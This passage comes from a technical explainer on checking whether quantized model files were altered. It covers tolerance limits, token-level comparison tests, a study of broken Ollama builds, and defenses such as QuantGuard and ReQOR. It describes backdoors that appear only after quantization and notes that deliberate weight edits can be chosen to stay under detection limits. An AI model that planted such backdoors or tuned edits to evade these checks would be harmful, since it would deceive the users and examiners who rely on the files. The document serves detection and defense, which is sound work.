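The limit depends heavily on which builds go into the calibration. Without the x86 pairs, it would have been 0.034%, and bartowski's file, at 0.13%, would have looked like tampering. The pooled limit also changes with the cutoff, from 0.19% at 0.1σ to 0.41% at 0.05σ and 0.08% at 0.2σ. Neither alternative cutoff caused a false alarm, but the 0.19% limit applies only with the 0.1σ cutoff.

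For the maximum statistic, honest Q4_K pairs reached 2.36σ. A typical step is much smaller, but an outlier can widen a block's range until one step is nearly 2σ, and a code that rounds differently then moves its weight by that much. Moving a single code as far as it could go gave a maximum of 2.40σ to 2.52σ, and five such edits gave at least 2.57σ. The gap between honest and edited files is only 0.04σ, and one more honest pair could easily close it, so a maximum slightly above 2.36σ should prompt a look at the weight rather than an accusation of tampering.

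The pooled tail fraction can also reveal faulty software. When Liu and Tsai made the shared scale of every Q4_K superblock 2% too large, perplexity rose above a million and the pooled tail fraction was 1.3%, almost seven times the limit. None of these limits protects against deliberate edits, which can be chosen to keep all three statistics below their limits.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, found the same drawback of broad calibration in a method for checking companies that run models for customers. The method feeds a company's output through a trusted copy of the model with the same random seed and measures how strongly the copy would have preferred other tokens. They set the limit by pooling scores from honest setups, including two types of Nvidia graphics processor. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the differences between the two processors were large enough to make a small change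 in sampling temperature, from 1.0 to 1.1, hard to detect. Detection was much better when the company and the examiner used the same processor. Large deviations, such as a 4-bit model in place of the original, were still easy to detect with the pooled limit.

It helps to narrow down the environment before setting a tolerance. If the model card names the llama.cpp release, the honest range need not include variation from other releases. An examiner with several rebuilds can also compare the suspect file with each one and keep the closest match. The examiner must then calibrate the same way, scoring each honest test file by its closest match among the other builds, or the limit will be too loose.

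### How many honest pairs are enough

Five pairs are very few for setting a limit. If six honest pairs are equally likely to have the largest value, the sixth will exceed the other five one time in six. Passing a test on one held-out pair is therefore weak support for a limit, since even a poor limit would pass most of the time.

The National Academies' *Testing of Body Armor Materials* (2012) gives the number of samples needed before the largest can serve as a limit. Suppose the examiner wants the limit to cover at least a share $p$ of all honest pairs. The probability that $n$ independent pairs all fall below that level is $p^n$. Keeping this risk at or below $\alpha$ requires

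$$n \ge \frac{\log \alpha}{\log p}.$$

The examiner needs 59 honest pairs to be 95% confident of covering 95% of such pairs, and 299 to be 95% confident of covering 99%. With five pairs, the confidence of covering 95% is only 23%. The formula assumes independent samples from the environments that quantizers use. Eleven builds form 55 pairs, but each build appears in ten of them, so the pairs provide far less information than 55 independent samples would.

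Another weakness of the held-out test is that it assumes bartowski's file is unaltered. That is reasonable, but nobody has confirmed it by reproducing the file exactly. If the file had exceeded the limit, the examiner could not have told whether the limit was too tight or the file had been altered. The examiner can avoid this problem by building a test file on a new machine.

A safety factor can make up for a small sample, but it reduces sensitivity. Yao and colleagues triple their limit. Doing the same with Liu and Tsai's limit would raise it to 0.57% and allow around 6 million random edits instead of 2 million.

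Any choice of limit trades false alarms against misses, and it helps to publish the trade-off. *VeriLLM* (2025), which presents a scheme for checking models that run on a decentralized network of computers, does so for one of its limits:

| Limit | False alarms | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5.2% | 0.03% |
| 0.03 | 2.3% | 0.08% |
| 0.05 (chosen) | 1.9% | 0.15% |
| 0.08 | 1.5% | 0.28% |
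| 0.10 | 1.4% | 0.41% |

A false-alarm rate of 1.9% may be fine for a service that can repeat a calculation, but it is high for accusations against people who publish models. If one file in a thousand had been altered, an examiner with these error rates would flag about 19 unaltered files for each altered one.

### Would a light fine-tune exceed the limit?

The floors come from random edits made after quantization, but many real changes happen before it. By the code-change formula, a fine-tune that moves every weight by 0.002σ should change about 0.7% of the codes in a Q4_K file, or about 8 million codes in a model with 1.1 billion weights. Each of those weights would then differ from its value in a rebuild from the base model by a full step, which is usually well over 0.1σ. The tail fraction should therefore be at least 0.7%, nearly four times the 0.19% limit.

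This is an inference from two separate results. Liu and Tsai did not run their test on fine-tunes. An easy check would be to quantize a fine-tune and its base with the same recipe and count the weights that differ.

By the same arithmetic, a fine-tune reaches the 0.19% limit when its average change is about 0.0005σ. The clean fine-tunes in Khilar's study changed the weights by 0.06% to 0.11% of their norm, which would alter roughly 0.2% to 0.3% of Q4_K codes. The lightest of them could pass as a legitimate build difference if the examiner knew nothing about the environment. With a known environment and a floor of 0.02%, it should be easy to detect.

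A fine-tune that changes only some tensors is harder to detect from the pooled tail fraction. If those tensors hold a tenth of the weights, changing 0.7% of their codes adds only 0.07 percentage points to the pooled fraction. The tail fraction of each changed tensor would still be about 0.7%, against a floor of 0.1% even for the noisier builds. An examiner should therefore calculate both the pooled and per-tensor fractions.

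### Why one tolerance can't serve every file

How much honest builds differ depends on the format. Between the same two builds, at least nine times as many Q4_K weights as Q5_K weights differed by more than 0.1σ. An examiner who applied Q4_K's limit to a Q5_K tensor would miss edits that a Q5_K limit would catch. Most honest Q8_0 builds match exactly, so they usually need no tolerance.

The right limit also depends on the model. Liu and Tsai compared builds with and without contraction for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion weights, and found that the share of bytes that differed grew with model size. A limit calibrated on the smallest model could therefore cause false alarms on the largest. It is safest to calibrate on the model being examined, which an examiner can do without the publisher's cooperation.

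Quantization steps also vary between layers. They are coarser in tensors with many outliers, and a Q4_K_M file mixes Q4_K and Q6_K. Yao and colleagues give each operation in a model its own limit. Karvonen and colleagues note that TOPLOC, an earlier method for checking model services, used a single limit for all models and did not detect quantization.

An unknown imatrix can make this approach unworkable, because different calibration text can change scales and codes throughout a file, even one that was made as described. The examiner could include rebuilds with several imatrices when setting the limit, but the limit might then be so loose that it catches only a different model. In that case the half-step check is more useful.

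Merges need separate limits. A rerun of a linear or slerp merge should match the published file to within 16-bit rounding, but a rerun of a DARE merge without the original random seed can differ by more, depending on the share of weight changes the merge keeps. For example, a 50/50 DARE merge might keep 60% of the changes from two parents, each with changes of typical size 0.02σ. Between two runs with different seeds, almost no weight should differ by more than 0.1σ, because a change that survives in only one run contributes about 0.017σ. If the merge keeps only 10% of the changes, the survivors are scaled up to ten times their original size, and around a tenth of all weights should differ by more than 0.1σ. These estimates assume that the changes follow a bell curve. A limit that allows 0.19% of weights to differ by more than 0.1σ would therefore be too loose for the first recipe and would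 reject every genuine copy of the second.

To set a tolerance for a DARE merge, the examiner can rerun the published recipe with many seeds and measure how much the results vary. Bin Adil and Aamir use a threshold of 0.30 for the gain to test whether a file is a merge at all, so it doesn't provide this tolerance.

### What an average error misses

The proposed standard that would record a hash of the quantization program also covers error tolerances. In *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, a single-author draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif (2026) asks whoever quantizes a model to sign a record of the largest absolute difference and the mean squared difference between the full-precision and quantized weights in each layer. Software that follows the standard should set maximum errors for each quantization method and reject files that exceed them. The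 March 2026 version leaves the limits to the software's developers.

Recording the error for each layer is better than giving one number for the whole file, and it would reveal a badly broken layer. Smaller changes would not show up in either measurement, because ordinary rounding error dominates both.

For steps of equal size Δ, honest rounding has a mean squared error of $\Delta^2/12$. Moving a random code one step up or down adds $\Delta^2$ to its squared error on average. If somebody alters a share $f$ of the codes, the mean squared error therefore rises by a factor of

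$$1 + 12f.$$

Altering 0.2% of the codes raises the mean squared error by 2.4%. To notice this, the examiner would have to know the unaltered tensor's error to within about 2%. Between two matched ARM builds, however, the same edits would raise the tail fraction from about 0.02% to more than 0.2%. A light fine-tune is even harder to detect from the mean squared error. Moving every weight in a Q4_K tensor by 0.002σ should change 0.7% of the codes, but it adds only about 0.07% to the error.

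The largest error in a layer is no more sensitive to edits, since it usually comes from a block with an outlier. If an outlier has stretched a block's step to 0.036, rounding alone can produce errors of up to 0.018 there. In an ordinary block with a step of 0.0054, moving a weight's code by one step leaves the weight at most 0.0081 from the original, so the edit would not change the layer's largest error.

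Setting limits "per quantization method" is also too coarse if the method is a label like Q4_K_M, as in the draft's example, because that label covers both Q4_K and Q6_K tensors. The mean squared error of a Q4_K tensor should be about 20 times that of a Q6_K tensor with the same σ, so a limit loose enough for Q4_K is much too loose for Q6_K. With AWQ, a layer can show a large error until the examiner undoes the method's scaling. The examiner would have to set limits for each tensor type and measure errors relative to σ after reversing any such transformation.

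The example in the draft lists a maximum absolute error of 0.0012 and a mean squared error of 0.00003. This is impossible because a mean squared error can't exceed the square of the maximum error, which here is 0.00000144. The numbers are presumably placeholders, but software could reject such a record without reading any weights.

A signature on the record shows only that the quantizer reported those errors. Whoever checks the file still has to calculate them from the weights. Anyone who has both the source and the quantized file can, with little extra effort, rebuild the file and compare it weight by weight.

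## What a matching file does not prove

If a quantized file matches an exact rebuild, the stated recipe produced it from the stated source, and nobody has altered it since. Only running the file can show whether it works well, because the recipe may be poor or the source may have a problem that only shows up after quantization.

### Seven broken files in an official library

In August 2026, Patodiya ran all 305 eligible builds in 15 model lines of Ollama's official library, 291 of them quantized and 14 at 16 bits. A build was eligible if it followed instructions, could write code and took up at most 8 GB.

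The study first had each build write 15 short Python functions and ran them against test cases. The tasks were easy enough that 23 working versions of Qwen2.5-Coder had solved all 15, so a very low score suggested a broken file rather than a weak model. A build was considered suspect if it solved at most two tasks while the higher-precision builds of the same model typically solved at least eight. The study then tested suspect builds on all 164 tasks of HumanEval+, a coding benchmark.

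Seven builds (2.3%) were non-functional, which Patodiya defines as solving fewer than 10% of the 164 tasks. Six of them solved none, and the other solved six tasks.

| Model | Non-functional builds | Comparison with a rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 4 (Q2_K and three Q3_K mixtures) | All identical |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1 (Q2_K) | Identical |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 (low-bit) | Not rebuilt, because access to the original weights requires accepting a license |

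All seven are among the 48 builds that use Q2_K or Q3_K mixtures and come from models with at most 4 billion weights. That is a failure rate of 14.6%, though Patodiya chose this group after seeing the results. Builds of one model also tend to fail together, so counting models is more informative. Three of 35 models were affected, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 22%.

The broken builds still run. When prompted for a one-line function that returns the length of a string, the Q3_K_M build of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B produced a fluent introduction, a function header and a description of the function, but no working code. An Ollama user later got the same failure from this build on a different kind of machine.

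To check whether something had gone wrong when Ollama converted the files, Patodiya downloaded the original weights of the Qwen and Phi models and quantized them without an importance matrix, since the files' metadata did not mention one. All five published files matched the rebuilt versions, so they were exactly what llama.cpp produces from those weights without an importance matrix.

Adding an importance matrix took three of the four failing versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B from solving no tasks to solving between 76 and 113 of the 164 (46% to 69%). The weights, software and tensor types were unchanged. Ollama's 4-bit build of the same model solved 80%.

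But leaving out the importance matrix doesn't always break a model. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B still worked when quantized by the same uncalibrated recipe, even though it has half as many weights and coarse rounding usually degrades small models more. So an examiner can't tell from the recipe alone whether a file will work.

### The reference has to match the recipe

In the first version of the study, from September 2026, Patodiya got the cause wrong, reporting five files in Ollama's library as defective because other publishers' files of the same models worked. Patodiya had chosen those reference files by publisher, without checking that they were made by the same recipe as Ollama's. For example, bartowski's version of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B uses an importance matrix and Ollama's does not, although both carry the same kind of label. In the later version, Patodiya replaced these references with rebuilds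 and withdrew the diagnosis.

The first version correctly reported that Ollama's files fail and some other publishers' files work. But it was a mistake to attribute the failures to the conversion, because the recipes also differed.

A reference file should therefore come from the same source weights and use the same tensor types and the same importance matrix (or none). An examiner can then change one thing at a time:

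| Published file | Rebuild with the same recipe | Rebuild with an importance matrix | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Works | Not needed | The published file is damaged or altered |
| Fails | Fails | Works | The recipe is poor |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The model can't tolerate so few bits, or the source or the software has a problem |

Patodiya counts a rebuild as working if it solves at least five of the 15 tasks and at least four more than the file it is compared with. In the first row, a tensor-by-tensor comparison should also show a difference, since identical weights, metadata and software should give the same answers.

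The same rule applies when comparing weights, since a different importance matrix changes codes throughout a file.

### Where behavior tests mislead

A behavior test measures the file together with the software, hardware and prompt format. Patodiya also tested 22 files community members had published on Hugging Face. Two DeepSeek Coder files from one repository failed on an Nvidia graphics processor, and neither contained a chat template. Without one, they solved six and four of the 15 tasks, and about nine in ten answers ran to the length limit.

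But the missing template can't be the whole explanation. According to the first version of the study, the files still did badly on the Nvidia processor when Patodiya supplied the template from Ollama's build. With the same template and the same version of Ollama, they solved 13 and 15 tasks on an Apple computer. The cause is unknown, but it may matter that both files predate llama.cpp's 2024 tokenizer fix. Anyone testing a file should use the hardware and software it will run on, and try a second system before blaming the file.

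The scoring can go wrong too. Patodiya's scorer initially failed all 305 builds on the same task, although most had written the standard solution. The test cases for that task were slow and timed out when many ran in parallel. Rescoring the failed tasks one at a time changed the result for 275 builds. The list of seven stayed the same, but the number of builds flagged for a closer look fell from 50 to 39.

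Comparing a file with higher-precision versions of the same model also can't reveal a problem they all share. All 12 builds of the smallest DeepSeek Coder model did badly. The 16-bit build solved 16 of the 164 tasks, or about 10%, while the model's developer reports 65% on the original version of the benchmark, with a different prompt. Seven of the 12 builds and one build of a very small Gemma model solved 16 tasks or fewer, but none of these eight counts toward the 2.3%.

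Within these limits, the short test seems to work well. Patodiya gave 49 other tasks to 66 of the builds that had passed it and found that none were broken. If the 66 were a random sample, up to about 4% of the passing builds could still be broken. The test takes about 30 seconds of generation per file, so a library could easily run it before publishing. Patodiya recommends testing low-bit files this way and, if one fails, either adding an importance matrix or not publishing it.

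Perplexity takes less work to check because it doesn't require running generated code, and it flagged every broken file Patodiya measured. But the size of the number doesn't distinguish a corrupted file from one made with a poor recipe. The faithful but uncalibrated Q2_K file of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B scored worse than the TinyLlama file with misordered rows but better than the model whose shared scales were 2% too large.

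Simple statistics on the output, such as how often it repeats itself, are less reliable. In the first version of the study, these statistics missed builds that produced fluent but wrong code and flagged some builds that worked.

### Comparing answers token by token

A more sensitive behavior test is the one from Karvonen and colleagues that compares each token a company's model produces with a trusted copy's choice. When a model picks a token, it gives every candidate $i$ a score $\ell_i$, and the software adds random noise $g_i$ multiplied by the sampling temperature $T$. The candidate with the highest total wins. If both sides use the same random seed, the noise is identical, so the examiner can calculate how far the company's token $t$ fell short of the trusted copy's favorite:

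$$\max_i(\ell_i + T g_i) - (\ell_t + T g_t).$$

Suppose $T$ is 1 and the trusted copy's totals are 5.1 + 0.3 = 5.4 for "cat" and 4.9 + 0.4 = 5.3 for "dog". The company's model has slightly different weights and scores "dog" at 5.1 before the noise, so it picks "dog" with a total of 5.5. The difference for this token, using the trusted copy's totals, is 5.4 − 5.3 = 0.1. For an honest company most differences are zero, since over 98% of its tokens match the trusted copy's. Averaging the differences over 300 tokens is enough to distinguish a 4-bit model from the original almost perfectly.

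That sensitivity becomes a problem if the company has disclosed that it runs a 4-bit model. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level*, a workshop paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tried the test on three small models in two 4-bit formats, NF4 and FP4. Some of the models were ordinary and others had been altered to misbehave after quantization. Using a trusted full-precision copy as its reference, the test flagged ordinary 4-bit models as well as altered ones.

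Karvonen and colleagues treat numerical precision as part of what the company has promised, so a 4-bit model should fail if the company promised 16 bits. It is therefore a little unfair to call this a failure of the method. The mistake is to use the 16-bit null distribution to judge a model that is supposed to be 4-bit, much as in the first version of Patodiya's study.

The workshop paper avoids mistaking quantization for alteration by comparing the served model with a baseline at the same precision. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the average difference is 0.002 for unaltered 16-bit models, 0.030 for unaltered 4-bit models and 0.050 for an altered 4-bit model. Both 4-bit models look altered against the 16-bit baseline, but only the altered one does against the 4-bit baseline. With this change, the test flagged every altered model in the experiments and none of the unaltered ones.

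These results are encouraging, but the models were small and the examiner needs a clean copy of the model for comparison. The test also responds to any change in the weights, so it would presumably flag a harmless fine-tune served under the base model's name. A positive result therefore shows that the model is different, not that it is malicious.

### Behavior that appears only after quantization

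A source checkpoint can be prepared so that it behaves normally at full precision and badly only after quantization, even when nobody tampers with the quantization. Rebuilding the quantized file from that source reproduces the bad behavior exactly. Liu and Tsai say that rebuilding gives no protection in this case, because the quantizer works correctly.

Testing the full-precision model doesn't help either. The quantized file itself needs testing, and general benchmarks are a poor way to do it. In *ReQOR*, Seo, Park and Park (2026) measured eight cases in which quantization raised the rate of bad behavior from 0% to an average of 68%. The average score on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, fell only from 64.5% to 63.4%, a drop most people would attribute to ordinary rounding.

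Asking the full-precision and quantized versions the same questions and comparing their answers is better. If the bad behavior appears in a share $r$ of answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent questions is

$$1 - (1 - r)^n.$$

In one of Seo and colleagues' experiments, a quantized model mentioned McDonald's in 22% of its answers to ordinary questions. Asking 15 such questions would give a 98% chance of seeing this behavior at least once. A behavior that appears once in a thousand answers would require about 3,000 questions for a 95% chance. The questions also have to be of the right kind, because a model that has become willing to help with harmful requests could still pass Patodiya's coding tasks.

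Several defenses try to remove the behavior without knowing what it is. *Breaking the Rounding Trap* (Zheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduced QuantGuard, which adjusts which way some weights round. In tests on six models in three formats, it reduced the rate of bad behavior to about that of a clean model. QVec, from *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026), treats the change that quantization makes to the weights as a task vector and counteracts it. Without the defense, a planted keyword appeared in more than 80% of answers, and the paper reports that QVec suppressed it without making the model less useful.

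Seo and colleagues later tested both against their own method, ReQOR, which feeds the same input to the full-precision and quantized versions of each matrix and measures how their outputs differ. Using only 50 ordinary prompts, it adds a small correction along the directions in which the outputs differ most. The main experiment had 36 combinations of model, attack and behavior. QuantGuard brought the rate below 4% in 35 but left it at 63% in the other. The full version of ReQOR brought it below 4% in 34, and its highest rate was 11%. QVec kept every rate below 7% but lowered the MMLU score by 5 to 11 points, which contradicts the claim that it does no harm.

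The differences were much larger for the eight cases mentioned above, which used another kind of attack:

| Defense | Bad behavior | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 63.4% |
| Small random noise added to the weights | 58.7% | 62.0% |
| QVec | 65.6% | 62.3% |
| QuantGuard | 69.4% | 63.3% |
| ReQOR, 32 directions per matrix | 6.9% | 63.6% |
| ReQOR, all measured directions | 0.3% | 64.0% |

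Seo and colleagues ran this comparison themselves and used one fixed setting of QVec throughout, so tuning might improve its results. They also did not test attacks designed to get around ReQOR. Their experiments, like those on QuantGuard, used the 8-bit format INT8 and the 4-bit formats NF4 and FP4, so it is unclear how well ReQOR or QuantGuard would work on GGUF, GPTQ or AWQ files. Still, QuantGuard's result in the table is a good reason not to assume that a defense that works against known attacks will work against new ones.

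They also tried correcting only one direction in each matrix. Correcting the direction in which the outputs differed most removed the bad behavior in all nine cases they tried. Correcting the strongest direction of the weight difference left the bad behavior at an average rate of 30%. An examiner who looks only at the weights could therefore miss the part of the quantization error that matters most.

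Defenses also complicate the checks on a file's origin. If QuantGuard makes some weights round the other way, the repaired file would fail both the half-step check and an exact rebuild. Random noise has a similar effect. In a tensor with a σ of 0.02, the noise level in the table (0.001) would change about 15% of Q4_K codes. ReQOR is easier to check because it leaves the quantized weights alone and stores its correction separately, which takes about 3% more memory with 32 directions per matrix. A publisher who uses one of the other defenses would have to list it in the manifest, with its settings and any random seed, or the repaired file would look like a tampered one.
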